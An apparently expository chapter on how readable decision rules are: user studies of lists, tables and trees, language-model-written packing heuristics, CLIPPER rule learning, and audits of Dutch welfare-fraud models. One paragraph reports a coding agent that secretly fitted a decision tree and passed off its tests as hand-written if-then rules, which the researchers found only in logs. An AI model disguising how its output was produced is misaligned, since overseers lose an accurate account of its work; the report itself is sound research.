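### Lists, sets, tables and trees

Rules can be layered by order as well as through intermediate concepts. Two studies offer evidence on how much harder order makes rules to follow by comparing decision lists with unordered rule sets.

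Lakkaraju and colleagues gave people either a decision set made with their own method or a decision list made with another. People with the set answered multiple-choice questions about the model's decisions faster and more accurately. When asked to describe a whole class in their own words, such as the patients to whom the model assigns a certain diagnosis, they were also about three times as accurate and wrote shorter descriptions. With a list, a correct description of a class has to include the exceptions made by earlier rules. But the two models came from different algorithms, so they may have differed in more than whether their rules were ordered.

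In *Multi-Value Rule Sets*, Wang (2017) compared five kinds of rule models learned from data on credit card defaults. Sixty-six undergraduates in a machine learning class used one model of each kind to predict the outcome for two people. The students were least accurate with rule lists, the only models whose rules were connected by "else-if", which Wang attributes to the order of the rules. Size doesn't explain the result, because the lists averaged 15 conditions, fewer than three of the other four kinds.

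This evidence is suggestive but limited. Each student made only two predictions with each kind of model. Wang also classes Ripper as unordered here but as ordered earlier in the paper. Response times were more closely related to the size of the model than to whether its rules were ordered. Students took longer with the lists than with the two most accurate kinds of model, but less time than with the two largest.

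Readers were fastest with Wang's own method, which also tied for the highest accuracy. The method allows several values in one condition, such as "married or divorced" or a list of four states. A rule that combines these two conditions replaces eight ordinary rules. The method groups values as an intermediate concept would, but writes the group out in the line where it applies. Its success fits the Harvard result that people read written-out concepts faster, although Wang's models were also the smallest in the comparison.

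The same rules can also be easier or harder to use depending on how they are printed, and the best format seems to depend on the question people have to answer. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (Yuan, Nov and Bertini, 2021) reviews several comparisons in which no format was consistently best. Huysmans and colleagues (2011) found that people did better with decision tables than with trees or lists of rules, and also preferred the tables. In another study, people did better with structured text than with trees or tables when they had to find the conditions that lead to a given action.

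In their own experiment, Yuan and colleagues arranged the conditions so that each feature had its own column. Participants answered much faster than with ordinary lines of text, and just as accurately. Replacing the text of the conditions with small graphics also saved time, but less. People therefore spend some of their time with a set of rules searching the page. Narayanan and colleagues suggested highlighting the observed conditions in the rules to make the relevant lines easier to find. Named concepts may also require searching, and showing the definition of "stable income" next to each rule that uses it might save a loan officer that step.

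### Longer rules that people find more convincing

People showed no general preference for shorter rules in the experiments reported in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*. The 390 participants, from the United States, Britain and Canada, made almost 3,000 judgments about which of two rules was more plausible. Each pair typically contained a shorter and a longer rule that covered a similar number of cases. The rules concerned traffic accidents, the quality of life in cities, film ratings and poisonous mushrooms. In two of these four domains, participants weakly preferred the longer rules.

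The researchers chose subjects that participants would understand but could not judge as experts, so participants had to rely on whether a rule sounded convincing. In related work on the quality of life in cities, people gave high ratings to a rule about hosting the Summer Olympics and low ratings to one that combined the number of records made in a city with the number of companies there. Both rules were easy to apply and separated good cities from bad ones well.

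These results do not contradict the Harvard experiments, which measured something different. The researchers distinguish *comprehensibility* (whether people can apply a model without mistakes) from *plausibility* (whether they accept it). An additional condition takes time to check, but it can also make a rule sound better informed.

This can be a problem for an audit, because applicants may be less inclined to question a refusal if the bank adds a condition that makes it sound more reasonable. Similarly, a study of clinical decision support that Lage and colleagues cite found that very detailed explanations increased doctors' trust in the system but also led them to rely on it too much. Short explanations, or none, prevented this overreliance but lowered trust.

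Other studies have found that larger models are sometimes easier to understand, or that a more complete explanation gives people a better idea of how a system works. This can happen when a shorter explanation leaves out something important, as the obvious explanation for Tomas's loan did.

### Rules and weights, on the page and from memory

A person who uses a model regularly will not look up the rules every time. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) tested what people can still do without the explanation in front of them. They trained small neural networks to classify wines and mushrooms from six features, then approximated each network with a decision tree and with a linear model that gives each feature a weight. One group saw the trees, another saw the weights, and a third saw one or the other, chosen at random for each question. The researchers call this third condition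 a hybrid, a use of the term unrelated to hybrid models that send some cases to a black box.

The analysis covers 340 people. Another 300 failed a comprehension test and could not take part. Participants first predicted the network's decision for 40 cases, sometimes with the explanation in view and sometimes without, and learned the right answer after each one. For another 40 cases, they had to change one feature to reverse the network's decision.

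With the tree in view, people correctly predicted the network's decision in 78.7% of the mushroom cases and 74.8% of the wine cases. From memory, their accuracy dropped to 63.9% on both datasets, where guessing would give 50%. People who had learned from weights did about as well from memory as with the weights in view. On the wine data, they reached 72.3% from memory, well above the tree group's 63.9%.

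In interviews, the researchers had asked 24 students to think aloud while they solved such tasks. To use a tree from memory, the students had to recall which feature came first, its threshold, and what followed on each side. One student compared a value with 0.56 when the correct threshold was 0.72. Students who saw weights often remembered only that a high value of some feature pointed to one type, which was enough for many cases.

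Which explanation was better also depended on the data. When people could see the explanation, trees were clearly better than weights for mushrooms, at 78.7% compared with 65.6%. The relationships in the mushroom data are less linear, which suits a tree, and the tree was also slightly smaller. Neither the number of levels in the tree (two or three) nor the number of features with weights (three or six) made a significant difference. But these sizes are all small, so the result is weak evidence about the trees with hundreds of end points in earlier sections.

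Reversing a decision was much harder. On the wine data, people succeeded in 43.6% of cases after learning from weights and 26.8% after learning from trees. On the mushroom data, the difference was not significant.

The low success rate with trees is probably due partly to misunderstanding and partly to the trees being surrogates for the network. For the cases in the experiment, the researchers made sure that the explanation agreed with the network 90% of the time, but the network did not always change its decision at the thresholds shown in the tree. People who had seen a tree made smaller changes, probably because they moved a value just past the threshold they remembered. That would reverse the tree's decision but not always the network's. Similarly, if the advice in a refusal letter comes from a surrogate, an applicant could follow it exactly and be refused again.

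Bin Rawshan and colleagues also built CoXAM, a computer model of how people choose between strategies. It simulates trading off a strategy's chance of success against the time it takes, and can also simulate forgetting parts of an explanation. Across the experimental conditions, the model's accuracy correlated more strongly with participants' accuracy when predicting decisions (0.91) than when reversing them (0.72).

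According to CoXAM, people who had learned from trees often did not reason from the tree. In about 43% of attempts to reverse a decision, they repeated a change they had made earlier, which was the least successful strategy. The researchers inferred this figure from the computer model, since nobody recorded what participants were thinking. They recommend using such simulations to find likely problems with an explanation before testing it on people, not to replace those tests.

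### Following a rule and finding its faults

All these experiments involved small models. The longest of the aliens' decision sets had ten lines plus any definitions, and the deepest trees in the 2026 study had three levels. It isn't safe to assume that each line would also add one to four seconds in a learned list with a thousand rules, which people would probably search by computer or not read in full.

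The participants were also a select group, though not experts. Lage and colleagues excluded 59% of the people they recruited, and the 2026 study turned away almost half of those it tested. The results therefore apply to people who grasp this kind of logic quickly. An ordinary applicant who gets a letter from the bank may find the rules harder, while a loan officer may find them easier after months of practice. The sessions, at 20 to 50 minutes, were too short to reproduce that practice.

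Auditors also have a different task from the participants, because they have to judge whether the rules are right rather than work out what they imply. Lage and colleagues describe a well-known case in which a model for pneumonia patients learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. In the hospital records, patients with asthma did die less often, but only because doctors treated them more aggressively. If the model were used to decide who needs urgent care, it could put these patients at risk. A reader can follow the rule without knowing anything about asthma, but needs to know something about it to see what is wrong with the rule.

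The alien experiments deliberately exclude this kind of knowledge because it would make the effects of length and layering harder to measure, so they can't show whether named concepts help auditors despite slowing readers down. An unfair definition of "stable income" may be easier to notice in one line than spread over a dozen written-out rules, although each of those rules may be quicker to apply.

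A direct test would plant a few faults in a lending policy, give the policy to experienced loan officers in both forms, and count how many faults they find in each. Lage and colleagues list finding errors among the real tasks that future studies should connect to their results, and note that such tasks are harder to study under controlled conditions.

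## Reading heuristics written by language models

A language model can write a decision procedure as a short computer program. The rule learners in earlier sections combine conditions from a fixed list, but a program can also use arithmetic and compare cases with each other. The program is still readable, at least to a programmer.

The best-studied examples come from FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) reports using it to find better *heuristics*, quick rules for problems that take too long to solve exactly.

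### How FunSearch writes a program

The user supplies a program that scores solutions and usually a skeleton, which is a working program with one function left open. In a packing problem, the skeleton takes each item in turn and puts it wherever the open function gives the highest score. FunSearch then repeats three steps:

1. It picks two earlier versions of the function, favoring high scores, and shows them to a language model, the worse one first.
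2. The model writes a new version.
3. FunSearch runs the new version on test problems. It discards versions that fail and stores the others with their scores.

The published FunSearch results took about a million samples from the language model. To keep its programs varied, FunSearch divides them into separate populations. Every four hours it clears the worse half of the populations and restarts each from a top program in a surviving one.

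FunSearch favors shorter programs only among those with the same scores on all test problems, whereas CORELS accepts a less accurate rule list if it is sufficiently shorter.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues report that the resulting programs "tend to be interpretable", meaning easier to understand than a list of numbers. The alternative in some of their mathematical problems was a list of more than 200,000 vectors, but in packing it is a rule that fits in one sentence.

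### Eleven branches and one rule

Herrmann and Pallez examined the packing programs line by line in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (2025, revised June 2026). In *online bin packing*, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin of fixed capacity before the next arrives, using as few bins as possible overall. The usual rule, *best fit*, puts each item into the bin where it leaves the least space. *First fit* uses the first bin with enough room.

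FunSearch produced the heuristic c12 for bins with a capacity of 150 and items of 20 to 100 units, with all sizes equally likely. The function scores each bin by how much space the item would leave in it. The item goes into the bin with the highest score, or the first of these if there is a tie.

| Space left | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 4 | Chosen first |
| 3 | 3 | Chosen next |
| 4–5 | 2 | Chosen next |
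| 6–7 | 1 | Chosen next |
| 8–9 | 0.9 | Never chosen |
| 10–12 | 0.95 | Never chosen |
| 13–15 | 0.97 | Never chosen |
| 16–18 | 0.98 | Never chosen |
| 19–20 | 0.98 | Never chosen |
| 21 | 0.98 | Never chosen |
| 22 or more | 0.99 | Chosen if no bin fits tightly |

c12 never leaves 12 or 15 units free in a bin, though an auditor reading its branches one by one might conclude that it slightly prefers leaving 15. An empty bin is always available, and even the largest item leaves 50 units free in it, which scores 0.99. c12 therefore never chooses a bin with a lower score. Herrmann and Pallez note that five of the eleven branches can be deleted without any effect. In effect, c12 either fills a bin to within 7 units of its capacity or leaves more than 21 units free.

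Working this out takes only a few minutes, but it requires knowing that the skeleton always offers an empty bin, which the function doesn't show. The function is one layer of the system, and its scores have no effect until the skeleton compares them.

Suppose an item of 45 units arrives when two open bins have 60 and 75 units free. Best fit puts the item in the first bin and leaves 15 units, which are wasted because no item is smaller than 20. c12 puts it in the second bin and leaves 30 units, which a later item may fill.

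In 1,000 simulated sequences of 500 items, c12 used 2.0% fewer bins than best fit on average. Herrmann and Pallez attribute this to the lack of small items and the large number of items. Leaving space open in a bin helps only if items that fit it arrive later. With fewer than about 90 items, best fit used fewer bins on average.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues' original benchmarks could not have shown this reversal, because even the smallest test set had 120 items per sequence. In those tests, FunSearch's advantage over best fit grew with the number of items. Someone who understands why c12 works would know to try shorter sequences.

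Herrmann and Pallez also wrote a simplified version, which uses best fit for bins that would have less than 7 units left and first fit for those that would have more than 21. It used the same number of bins as c12 in 68.8% of sequences and never differed by more than one bin. The two versions can still put items in different bins. That hardly matters for packing, but a bank's simplified lending policy would not be equivalent to the original just because it approved the same number of applicants.

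### A score that depends on the neighboring bin

Another FunSearch heuristic, c14, is for bins with a capacity of 100 and item sizes that follow a Weibull distribution, in which medium sizes are the most common. It has far fewer lines than c12 but is much harder to understand. For an item of size *s*, a bin with free space *b* and a capacity of *c*, it works as follows:

1. Compute (*b* − *c*)²/*s* + *b*²/*s*² + *b*²/*s*³.
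2. Make the result negative unless the item fills the bin exactly.
3. Subtract from each bin's score the score of the bin before it.

The first two steps are fairly easy to follow. In practice the formula gives lower values for emptier bins, so after the sign change the emptiest bin scores highest. Up to this point, the heuristic fills a bin exactly if it can and otherwise opens a new one.

The third step changes which bin scores highest. Suppose an item of 20 units arrives and the open bins have 30, 60 and 70 units free, in that order, followed by an empty bin. After two steps their scores are about −247, −89, −58 and −26, so the empty bin has the highest score. After the third step the scores are −247, 158, 32 and 32, and the item goes into the bin with 60 units free. If the bins with 60 and 70 units free are swapped, the item goes into the one with 70. In both cases, the item goes into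 the bin right after the fullest one.

Reading the code is enough to discover that the order of the bins matters. If a bank's program scored Nora partly by who applied just before her, an auditor could object without further analysis. But the code doesn't show the third step's overall effect across thousands of decisions.

Herrmann and Pallez ran c14 on 50,000 items and compared every decision with *worst fit*, which chooses the bin with the most room. When neither rule opened a new bin, both usually chose the same bin. But c14 often opened a new bin when worst fit would have used an existing one, mostly when the item would have left less than about 20 units in that bin. They concluded that c14 roughly follows three instructions: fill a bin exactly if possible, otherwise use worst fit if more than 20 units would remain, and otherwise open a new bin. This description still differs noticeably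 from what c14 does.

The threshold of about 20 appears nowhere in the code. Herrmann and Pallez needed their expertise in scheduling and several rounds of experiments to find it, and they say they would have had to do the same for a black box.

They had similar trouble with a heuristic from Evolution of Heuristics (EoH), a 2024 system in which a language model develops ideas in plain language alongside the code. The heuristic's formula combines exponentials and a square root. A comment in the code describes one term as a penalty for large bins, but the term adds 0.5 to a bin's score if the bin's free space is more than four times the item's size. The item goes into the bin with the highest score, so the term favors these bins, and an auditor who relied on the comment would conclude the opposite.

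### Two thresholds in place of the code

Herrmann and Pallez then turned what they had learned into a general heuristic with two thresholds, *a* and *b*. An item goes into the best-fitting bin if at most *a* units would remain. Otherwise it goes into a bin where at least about *b* units would remain, chosen by a standard rule such as first fit. If there is no such bin, the item goes into a new one.

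On the item sizes c12 was made for, first fit with thresholds of 5 and 24 used 0.71% fewer bins than c12 and 2.71% fewer than best fit. On the item sizes c14 was made for, worst fit with thresholds of 1 and 21 used 0.12% fewer bins than c14 and 3.39% fewer than best fit. The advantage over c14 is tiny, but the replacement rule is much easier to understand. All the experiments, including the search for good thresholds, ran within minutes on a laptop.

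The new heuristic also did better than c12 and c14 on other distributions of item sizes. This comparison somewhat favors the new heuristic, because Herrmann and Pallez chose new thresholds for each distribution but did not change the FunSearch programs. They also tried only a limited range of distributions. Like c12, the new heuristic can do badly when there are few items. For thresholds of 5 and 24 and a capacity of 150, their worst-case formula gives 19% more bins than necessary.

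They concede that it may have helped to know in advance, from FunSearch, that something better than best fit existed. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had already described the general strategy of packing tightly or else leaving more room, but not the thresholds or the conditions under which it fails.

### Readable and understood

A program is *readable* if a person can follow what each line does. Herrmann and Pallez use "interpretable" in a stricter sense, for programs where people can understand why the program behaves as it does and learn something from it. In their view, nobody looking at the code for c14 or the EoH heuristic could have predicted that it would beat best fit.

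This is a strict test. CORELS's list for the Florida defendants is easy to understand in other ways, but nobody could tell from reading it how often it would be right. c14 also fails an easier test, because a reader cannot state its overall policy from the code. A patient reader can calculate any one of its decisions, which is roughly what experiments on simulatability measure, but the overall policy usually matters more for an audit.

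Length is a poor guide to how easy a heuristic is to read. c12 is longer than c14, and half of its branches are useless, but they are easy to find because each does only one thing. A preference for fewer characters, such as FunSearch's, does not discourage a short line that makes every score depend on another.

Having the code still let Herrmann and Pallez delete branches, stop c14 after its second step and test replacements on the same items. A stronger example comes from FunSearch's own work on the cap set problem, which asks how many points a grid with three positions per dimension can hold without any three lying in a line. Romera-Paredes and colleagues noticed that one program treated twelve coordinates as four groups of three. They confirmed that its solution had a corresponding symmetry and then searched only for symmetric solutions. The first program had raised the best lower bound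 on the growth rate of such sets from 2.2180 to 2.2184, and the narrower search raised it to 2.2202.

Newer systems produce much more code. AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, can evolve whole codebases instead of single functions. In *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026), mathematicians recall that AlphaEvolve took one night to find a program that far outperformed their earlier ones, "but we didn't understand why".

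One response is to give up some performance. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) uses AlphaEvolve to write programs that predict how people and language models play a repeated game. For interpretation, the researchers chose the simplest programs that fit the data well instead of the best-fitting ones. They treat even these simpler programs as hypotheses about how the players reason.

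### Building explanation into the search

Other researchers have tried to make the search itself produce explanations. *EvoSpeak* (Xu, Liu and Ong, 2025) uses a language model before and after *genetic programming*, an older method that evolves formulas by recombining and mutating them. The formulas choose a factory machine's next job, and can become too deeply nested for people to follow. The language model first proposes a starting population based on existing formulas. After the search, it describes the winning formula in plain language.

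In six tests with a single objective, the better starting population significantly improved the result in three and made no significant difference in the others. In one test, for instance, the average time jobs spent in the factory fell from 571.0 to 564.8 units. These figures don't measure the quality of the explanations, which Xu and colleagues planned to assess only qualitatively for clarity, usefulness and fidelity to the formula. Nobody could work out which job comes next from one sample explanation, that processing time matters more when the goal is to finish jobs quickly, though it seems sensible. An auditor would have to check the description against the formula, as with a surrogate.

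FunSearch looks for good code, and people look for the idea behind it afterwards. *Back to the Beginning of Heuristic Design* (Nguyen, Bui and colleagues, 2026) reverses this order with a knowledge-first method. The language model proposes a principle, writes a program to test it, and revises the principle based on the program's score. For packing, a principle might be "never leave a gap too small for another item unless the gap is very small".

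Nguyen and colleagues derived limits on how far each kind of search can fall short of the best possible heuristic on new problems:

- Code first: √(I(program; data) / 2*n*)
- Knowledge first: δ + √(I(principle; data) / 2*n*)

*n* is the number of training problems, and losses range from 0 to 1. The *mutual information* I measures how strongly the final choice depends on the particular training problems, and a higher value means a greater risk of overfitting. δ is the most that performance can drop when a standard program for the same principle replaces a specially tuned one.

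If there are 50 training problems and I is 4 for the program and 1 for the principle, the limits are 0.2 for code first and δ + 0.1 for knowledge first. Knowledge first then has the lower limit if δ is below 0.1. Both are upper limits and assume a search that finds the best candidate on the training data, so they cannot prove that one method will do better in practice. In bin packing, δ may well be small, since Herrmann and Pallez found that several pairs of thresholds worked about equally well, though the details matter more for c14's exact behavior.

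Nguyen and colleagues report that knowledge-first search was more efficient than code-first search, transferred better to other problems and often performed better. Combining the two improved results further. These results measure performance, and a high score doesn't prove that a program follows its stated principle.

A builder can also influence the code through examples. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design*, found that the example code in a prompt and the instructions attached to it most strongly influence the algorithm a model writes. They used this finding to improve performance, but a builder could presumably also supply examples written in a style that auditors can easily check.

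### Rules about people

Two studies from October 2026 apply language models to records about people. Unlike in bin packing, a bad rule here can harm people, and a simulation cannot show within seconds whether the rule works.

In *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026) had a language model write ten yes-or-no features for predicting who would default on a home-equity credit line. A search replaced features that contributed little, and a linear model weighted each feature. One of the final features is whether an applicant has fewer than 15 satisfactory credit accounts. The system was right in 69.0% of test cases, compared with 50.7% when the language model judged applicants directly. In its direct judgments, the language model labeled 81% of a balanced test set as at risk, a bias the researchers saw only when they looked at each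 class separately.

A language model also reads each applicant's record and answers the ten questions, and this is the system's weak point. If the model misreads a number, the transparent part of the system works from a false answer, so Butler and colleagues recommend testing this step separately. But all ten final features are numerical thresholds, so ordinary code could check them without a language model.

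*Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (Kumar, Cohen and Cohen, 2026) avoids this problem with CLIPPER, whose finished rules run as ordinary code. CLIPPER prompts a language model with up to 100 training records to write one rule. It then tests the rule on all the training data, gives more weight to the cases that the rules so far get wrong, and prompts for another. It combines the accepted rules in a weighted vote. SLIPPER, the older method that CLIPPER builds on, works the same way but finds its rules by conventional search. The table shows error rates with 1,200 training records. For these results, CLIPPER also received a list of the best single condition for each feature.

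| Data set | CLIPPER | SLIPPER | CORELS |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 31.8% | 32.9% | 34.8% |
| Home-equity credit (HELOC) | 29.6% | 30.5% | 31.6% |
| Income (Adult) | 15.4% | 15.6% | 17.8% |
| Stroke | 5.1% | 4.9% | 4.9% |

With 2,000 records, SLIPPER was slightly ahead on average over seven data sets. CLIPPER's median number of rules ranged from 4.5 to 13.5 across settings and training sizes, but one model had 74 rules.

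One printed rule predicts an income above $50,000 for people who are married, have at least 13 years of education, work at least 40 hours a week and are at least 30 years old. An auditor can see immediately that the rule uses marital status and age. The comment above the code lists education, marriage and working hours but not age.

Judging by the weights in the log, the rule's first three conditions covered 17 high earners and 8 other people among 250 training records. Adding the age condition excluded 2 of those 8 people and none of the high earners. The age condition is therefore based on two people, which nobody could tell from the finished rule.

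The model also uses its existing associations with the words in the data. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the names of features and categories with meaningless codes, the average error rose from 22.7% to 23.8%, and the error on the COMPAS data rose from 33.5% to 36.0%. This background knowledge helps when records are few, but it could include prejudices as well as facts. Kumar and colleagues caution that accurate, executable rules are not automatically suitable for decisions about individuals.

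The researchers also asked general-purpose coding agents to write short if-then classifiers for the same tasks. In 10 of 24 runs, an agent using OpenAI's Sol model installed standard machine-learning software. In one of these runs, on the credit data, it fitted a decision tree and copied the tree's tests into if-then statements. The submitted program looked like any other set of rules, and the researchers learned how it was made only from the logs. They conclude that "readable rules alone do not reveal how they were found." After they explicitly prohibited this approach, Sol's average error on seven data sets rose from 20.7% to 22.9%.

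## Investigations of deployed welfare-fraud models

Many governments use scoring models to decide whom to investigate for welfare fraud. Few independent evaluations exist of deployed systems in welfare and employment, according to *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency. Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom, produced two unusually detailed ones, of models from Rotterdam and Amsterdam. Rotterdam used a tree ensemble too large for anyone to understand as a whole. Amsterdam chose a type of model that people can read and tested it for bias before relying on it.

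### Rotterdam's 500 trees

About 30,000 people in Rotterdam receive welfare. From 2017 to 2021, the city ranked them with a model first built by the consulting firm Accenture, and each year it investigated roughly the 1,000 people with the highest risk scores. Some only had to send in documents, while others had investigators come into their homes, look through the laundry and count toothbrushes.

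The model is a set of boosted trees. Lighthouse Reports counted 500 trees with up to nine questions each, so a tree has at most ten end points and the whole model has up to 5,000. A person reaches one end point in each tree, and the model adds up the 500 values assigned to those end points and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Its 315 inputs include age, gender, neighborhood, about 20 measures of language and 54 subjective assessments by caseworkers. By comparison, the ensembles that logic solvers explained within seconds had 50 trees per class and at most 60 features.

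A committee convened by the Dutch nonprofit Algorithm Audit considered what the city could tell people about why it had selected them. *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023) reports the committee's conclusion that the city could give only a statistical answer, such as how many trees had selected a person because of age and how many because of housing. The committee thought this was too complicated to be a meaningful explanation and made it practically impossible to object. It wanted the letters sent to these people to name an age range and a type of housing, as a letter based on a single rule could.

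### Two years to get the model

Lighthouse Reports made more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries. Of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam shared the code for its welfare-fraud model. The city first released the training code, the list of inputs with their relative importance, performance evaluations and a handbook for its data scientists. It handed over the trained model file only after months of negotiation, when it faced the prospect of a court case.

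Rotterdam refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts of each input instead. The web page containing the charts accidentally included the real records in its source code. Feathers (2023), in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, presents this accident as typical of how hard it is to get such facts. The records covered 12,707 people but left out their names and postcodes. They also lacked the result of each investigation, which the city never released.

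### What running the model revealed

The reporters tested every input in two ways. First, they compared the scores of real groups in the training data, such as men and women. Then they changed only the input being tested. For gender, they made two copies of the data, set everyone to male in one and female in the other, and scored both. Only gender differs between the copies, so any change in a person's score comes from the model's use of that input. Like the city, the reporters counted a score as high-risk if it was in the top 10%.

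The two tests often produced different results. In the real data, parents were over-represented in the high-risk group by a factor of almost 1.7. When the reporters changed everyone's record to show one child and left most other inputs unchanged, the factor was only 1.09. Most of the difference therefore came from other information in parents' records, such as having been in a relationship.

By contrast, the gender gap was larger when only gender changed. Women's average score was then almost 0.02 higher than men's, compared with 0.01 higher in the real data. Something else in the women's records, perhaps better Dutch, partly hid the effect. An auditor who compared only group averages would have underestimated how much the model used gender directly. With only gender changed, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to land in the high-risk group.

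Neither result was available from the documents. The city's list gave the importance of each input, which does not show whether the input raises or lowers the score. In an ensemble, the same input can do both. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023) explains that being male can raise one person's score and lower another's, because a tree may use language skills to score men and information about children to score women.

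The same article describes a typical 30-year-old man, who ranks 16,815th from the bottom of the list. People ranked above about 27,000 risk an investigation. Changing his gender moves him up 4,542 places, giving him two children adds 2,134, ending a long relationship adds 3,267 and having trouble paying bills adds 1,959, which puts him at about 28,700. The size of each step depends on the order of the changes, as in the calculation of Shapley values. The ranks are approximate because the city gave only the mean and spread of the real scores, so the reporters had to simulate the other 30,000 people.

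Language had a larger effect than gender. People were 2.22 times as likely to be high-risk when every measure of their Dutch was set to poor as when every measure was set to good. A migrant mother with money problems, a profile combining several such characteristics, was more than five times as likely to be high-risk as a single Dutch man with the opposite characteristics.

Some of the altered records may describe unlikely people, such as a parent over 60 with a small child. To limit this, the reporters identified more than 130 dependencies between inputs and changed those inputs together. They also repeated the tests on artificial records, with mostly similar results. They could not test whether the groups with high scores broke the rules more often, because they did not have the results of the welfare investigations. A high score for young people could therefore reflect a real difference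 in rule-breaking, a history of checking young people more, or noise.

The city's own evaluation found the model only 50% more accurate than random selection. Random checks found a violation, deliberate or not, in about 21% of cases. If "50% more accurate" refers to that share, about 32 of every 100 people the model selected would have broken a rule.

### Faults that a reader could find

One fault in Rotterdam's system was visible without running it. Caseworkers could write a general comment about a person, though their manual did not mention that the model used these comments. The system turned any comment into a 1 and an empty field into a 0, so "shows no desire to achieve results" had the same effect on the score as "shows desire to achieve results". El Aazani and colleagues' committee ruled out such fields for the same reason.

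Reading the list of inputs also helped identify possible discrimination. In 2021, two years before the journalists published their tests, Rotterdam's Court of Audit warned that using fluency in Dutch as an input could lead to discrimination. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that anyone could have identified the model's racial and gender biases before the city used it, by examining its categories in light of the history of Dutch welfare. The journalists' tests support this claim for language.

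But a list of inputs does not show which of them do the most damage, or how well the training data supports them. The committee judged 17 of Rotterdam's inputs one by one and accepted six, including age. It rejected gender, neighborhood, low literacy, number of children and assertiveness, among others. Age was by far the most important input in the model, yet it rested on very little evidence. The training data had only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample of the same size would have had about 880.

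Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had led to similar conclusions. The city confirmed that it had never run a script in the model's code for detecting unequal treatment, although it had run comparable checks. It changed the selection of inputs four times before suspending the model in 2021, after an external review. It came to regard the language inputs as an unacceptable proxy for migrant background, but pointed out that some residents born in the Netherlands also have low literacy. Its director of income, Annemarie de Rotte, said the city had opened the model to scrutiny partly to learn from others.

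### Amsterdam's model, one curve per feature

Amsterdam wanted to avoid another scandal of this kind. Its model, Smart Check, did the first check of new welfare applications, normally a caseworker's job, and marked some as "investigation-worthy". The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated.

Smart Check was an *explainable boosting machine*. Like Rotterdam's model, this type of model adds up the outputs of many small trees, but each tree looks at only one feature. All the trees for one feature can then be added together into a single curve, which shows how much each value of that feature raises or lowers the total. Hundreds or thousands of trees become one curve per feature, and anyone can plot the curves. (The method can also add terms for pairs of features, which are harder to read.)

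In an invented example, an applicant starts at −0.4. The curve for earlier benefits adds 0.3, the curve for assets adds 0.5 and the curve for registered addresses subtracts 0.1. The total is 0.3, which the logistic function converts to a score of 0.57. Smart Check flagged scores above 0.56, so this applicant would face an investigation. If assets had added 0.4 instead of 0.5, the score would have been 0.55 and the application would not have been flagged.

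Each feature's contribution stays the same whatever values the other features take, unlike the effect of gender in Rotterdam's trees. This makes checking a sufficient reason as easy as it is for a scorecard.

Smart Check used 15 features. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the system, groups the data into home address, housing situation, earlier benefits, assets and income. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) names three of them: whether someone had applied for or received benefits before, the sum of their assets, and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins such as postcodes. Welfare recipients on an advisory council had pressed the city to use fewer inputs and leave out age, though they opposed the whole project.

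The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports found that more than half of these cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", while the city's caseworkers flagged only around 7% of beneficiaries in practice. The city also admitted that the labels depended partly on subjective judgment. If caseworkers had been harsher on one group, the curves would reproduce that difference.

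None of this is visible in the curves. As with the bank's rules, checking whether the model treats groups equally requires data about the applicants.

### Four ways to count errors

For Smart Check, the city did share figures on how often its first model was right and wrong about different groups. The table converts the published percentages for applicants with and without Dutch nationality into numbers per 1,000.

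| Per 1,000 applicants | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, worth investigating | 354 | 209 |
| Flagged, not worth investigating | 177 | 137 |
| Not flagged, worth investigating | 243 | 261 |
| Not flagged, not worth investigating | 226 | 393 |

From these four numbers, an auditor can calculate several measures of fairness, which divide the same errors by different totals.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
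|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | All flagged ÷ everyone | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged ÷ everyone | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ all not worth investigating | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ all flagged | 33.33% | 39.60% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures. A non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate had a 44% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch applicant. The model treated Dutch applicants worse on the fourth measure, because a larger share of their flags were mistaken.

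The measures conflict because 597 per 1,000 non-Dutch applicants had the label "investigation-worthy", compared with 470 per 1,000 Dutch applicants. If a model flagged the same share of both groups and was wrong about the same share of those it flagged, it would wrongly flag the same number per 1,000 in each group. But the false positive rate divides that number by the applicants without the label, who number 403 per 1,000 in the non-Dutch group and 530 in the Dutch group. The rates would therefore differ unless the model wrongly flagged nobody.

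Reducing bias on one measure can also reduce it on a second while increasing it on a third. Lighthouse Reports' claim that reducing bias on one measure will always increase it on another is slightly stronger than the mathematics supports. Suppose the city had cut the false positive rate for non-Dutch applicants to the Dutch level and changed nothing else. It would have wrongly flagged 104 per 1,000 of them instead of 177. The gap between the two groups in the share flagged would have shrunk from 18 percentage points to 11. But only 23% of the flags for non-Dutch applicants would have been mistaken, compared with 40% for Dutch applicants, so the gap in false discovery rates would have grown from 6 points to 17.

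Amsterdam chose to equalize the false positive share across groups. It reasoned that needless investigations harm the people investigated, so every group should bear the same burden. It considered the false discovery rate more a measure of the model's efficiency. The choice depends on values, so reading or testing the model could not have settled it.

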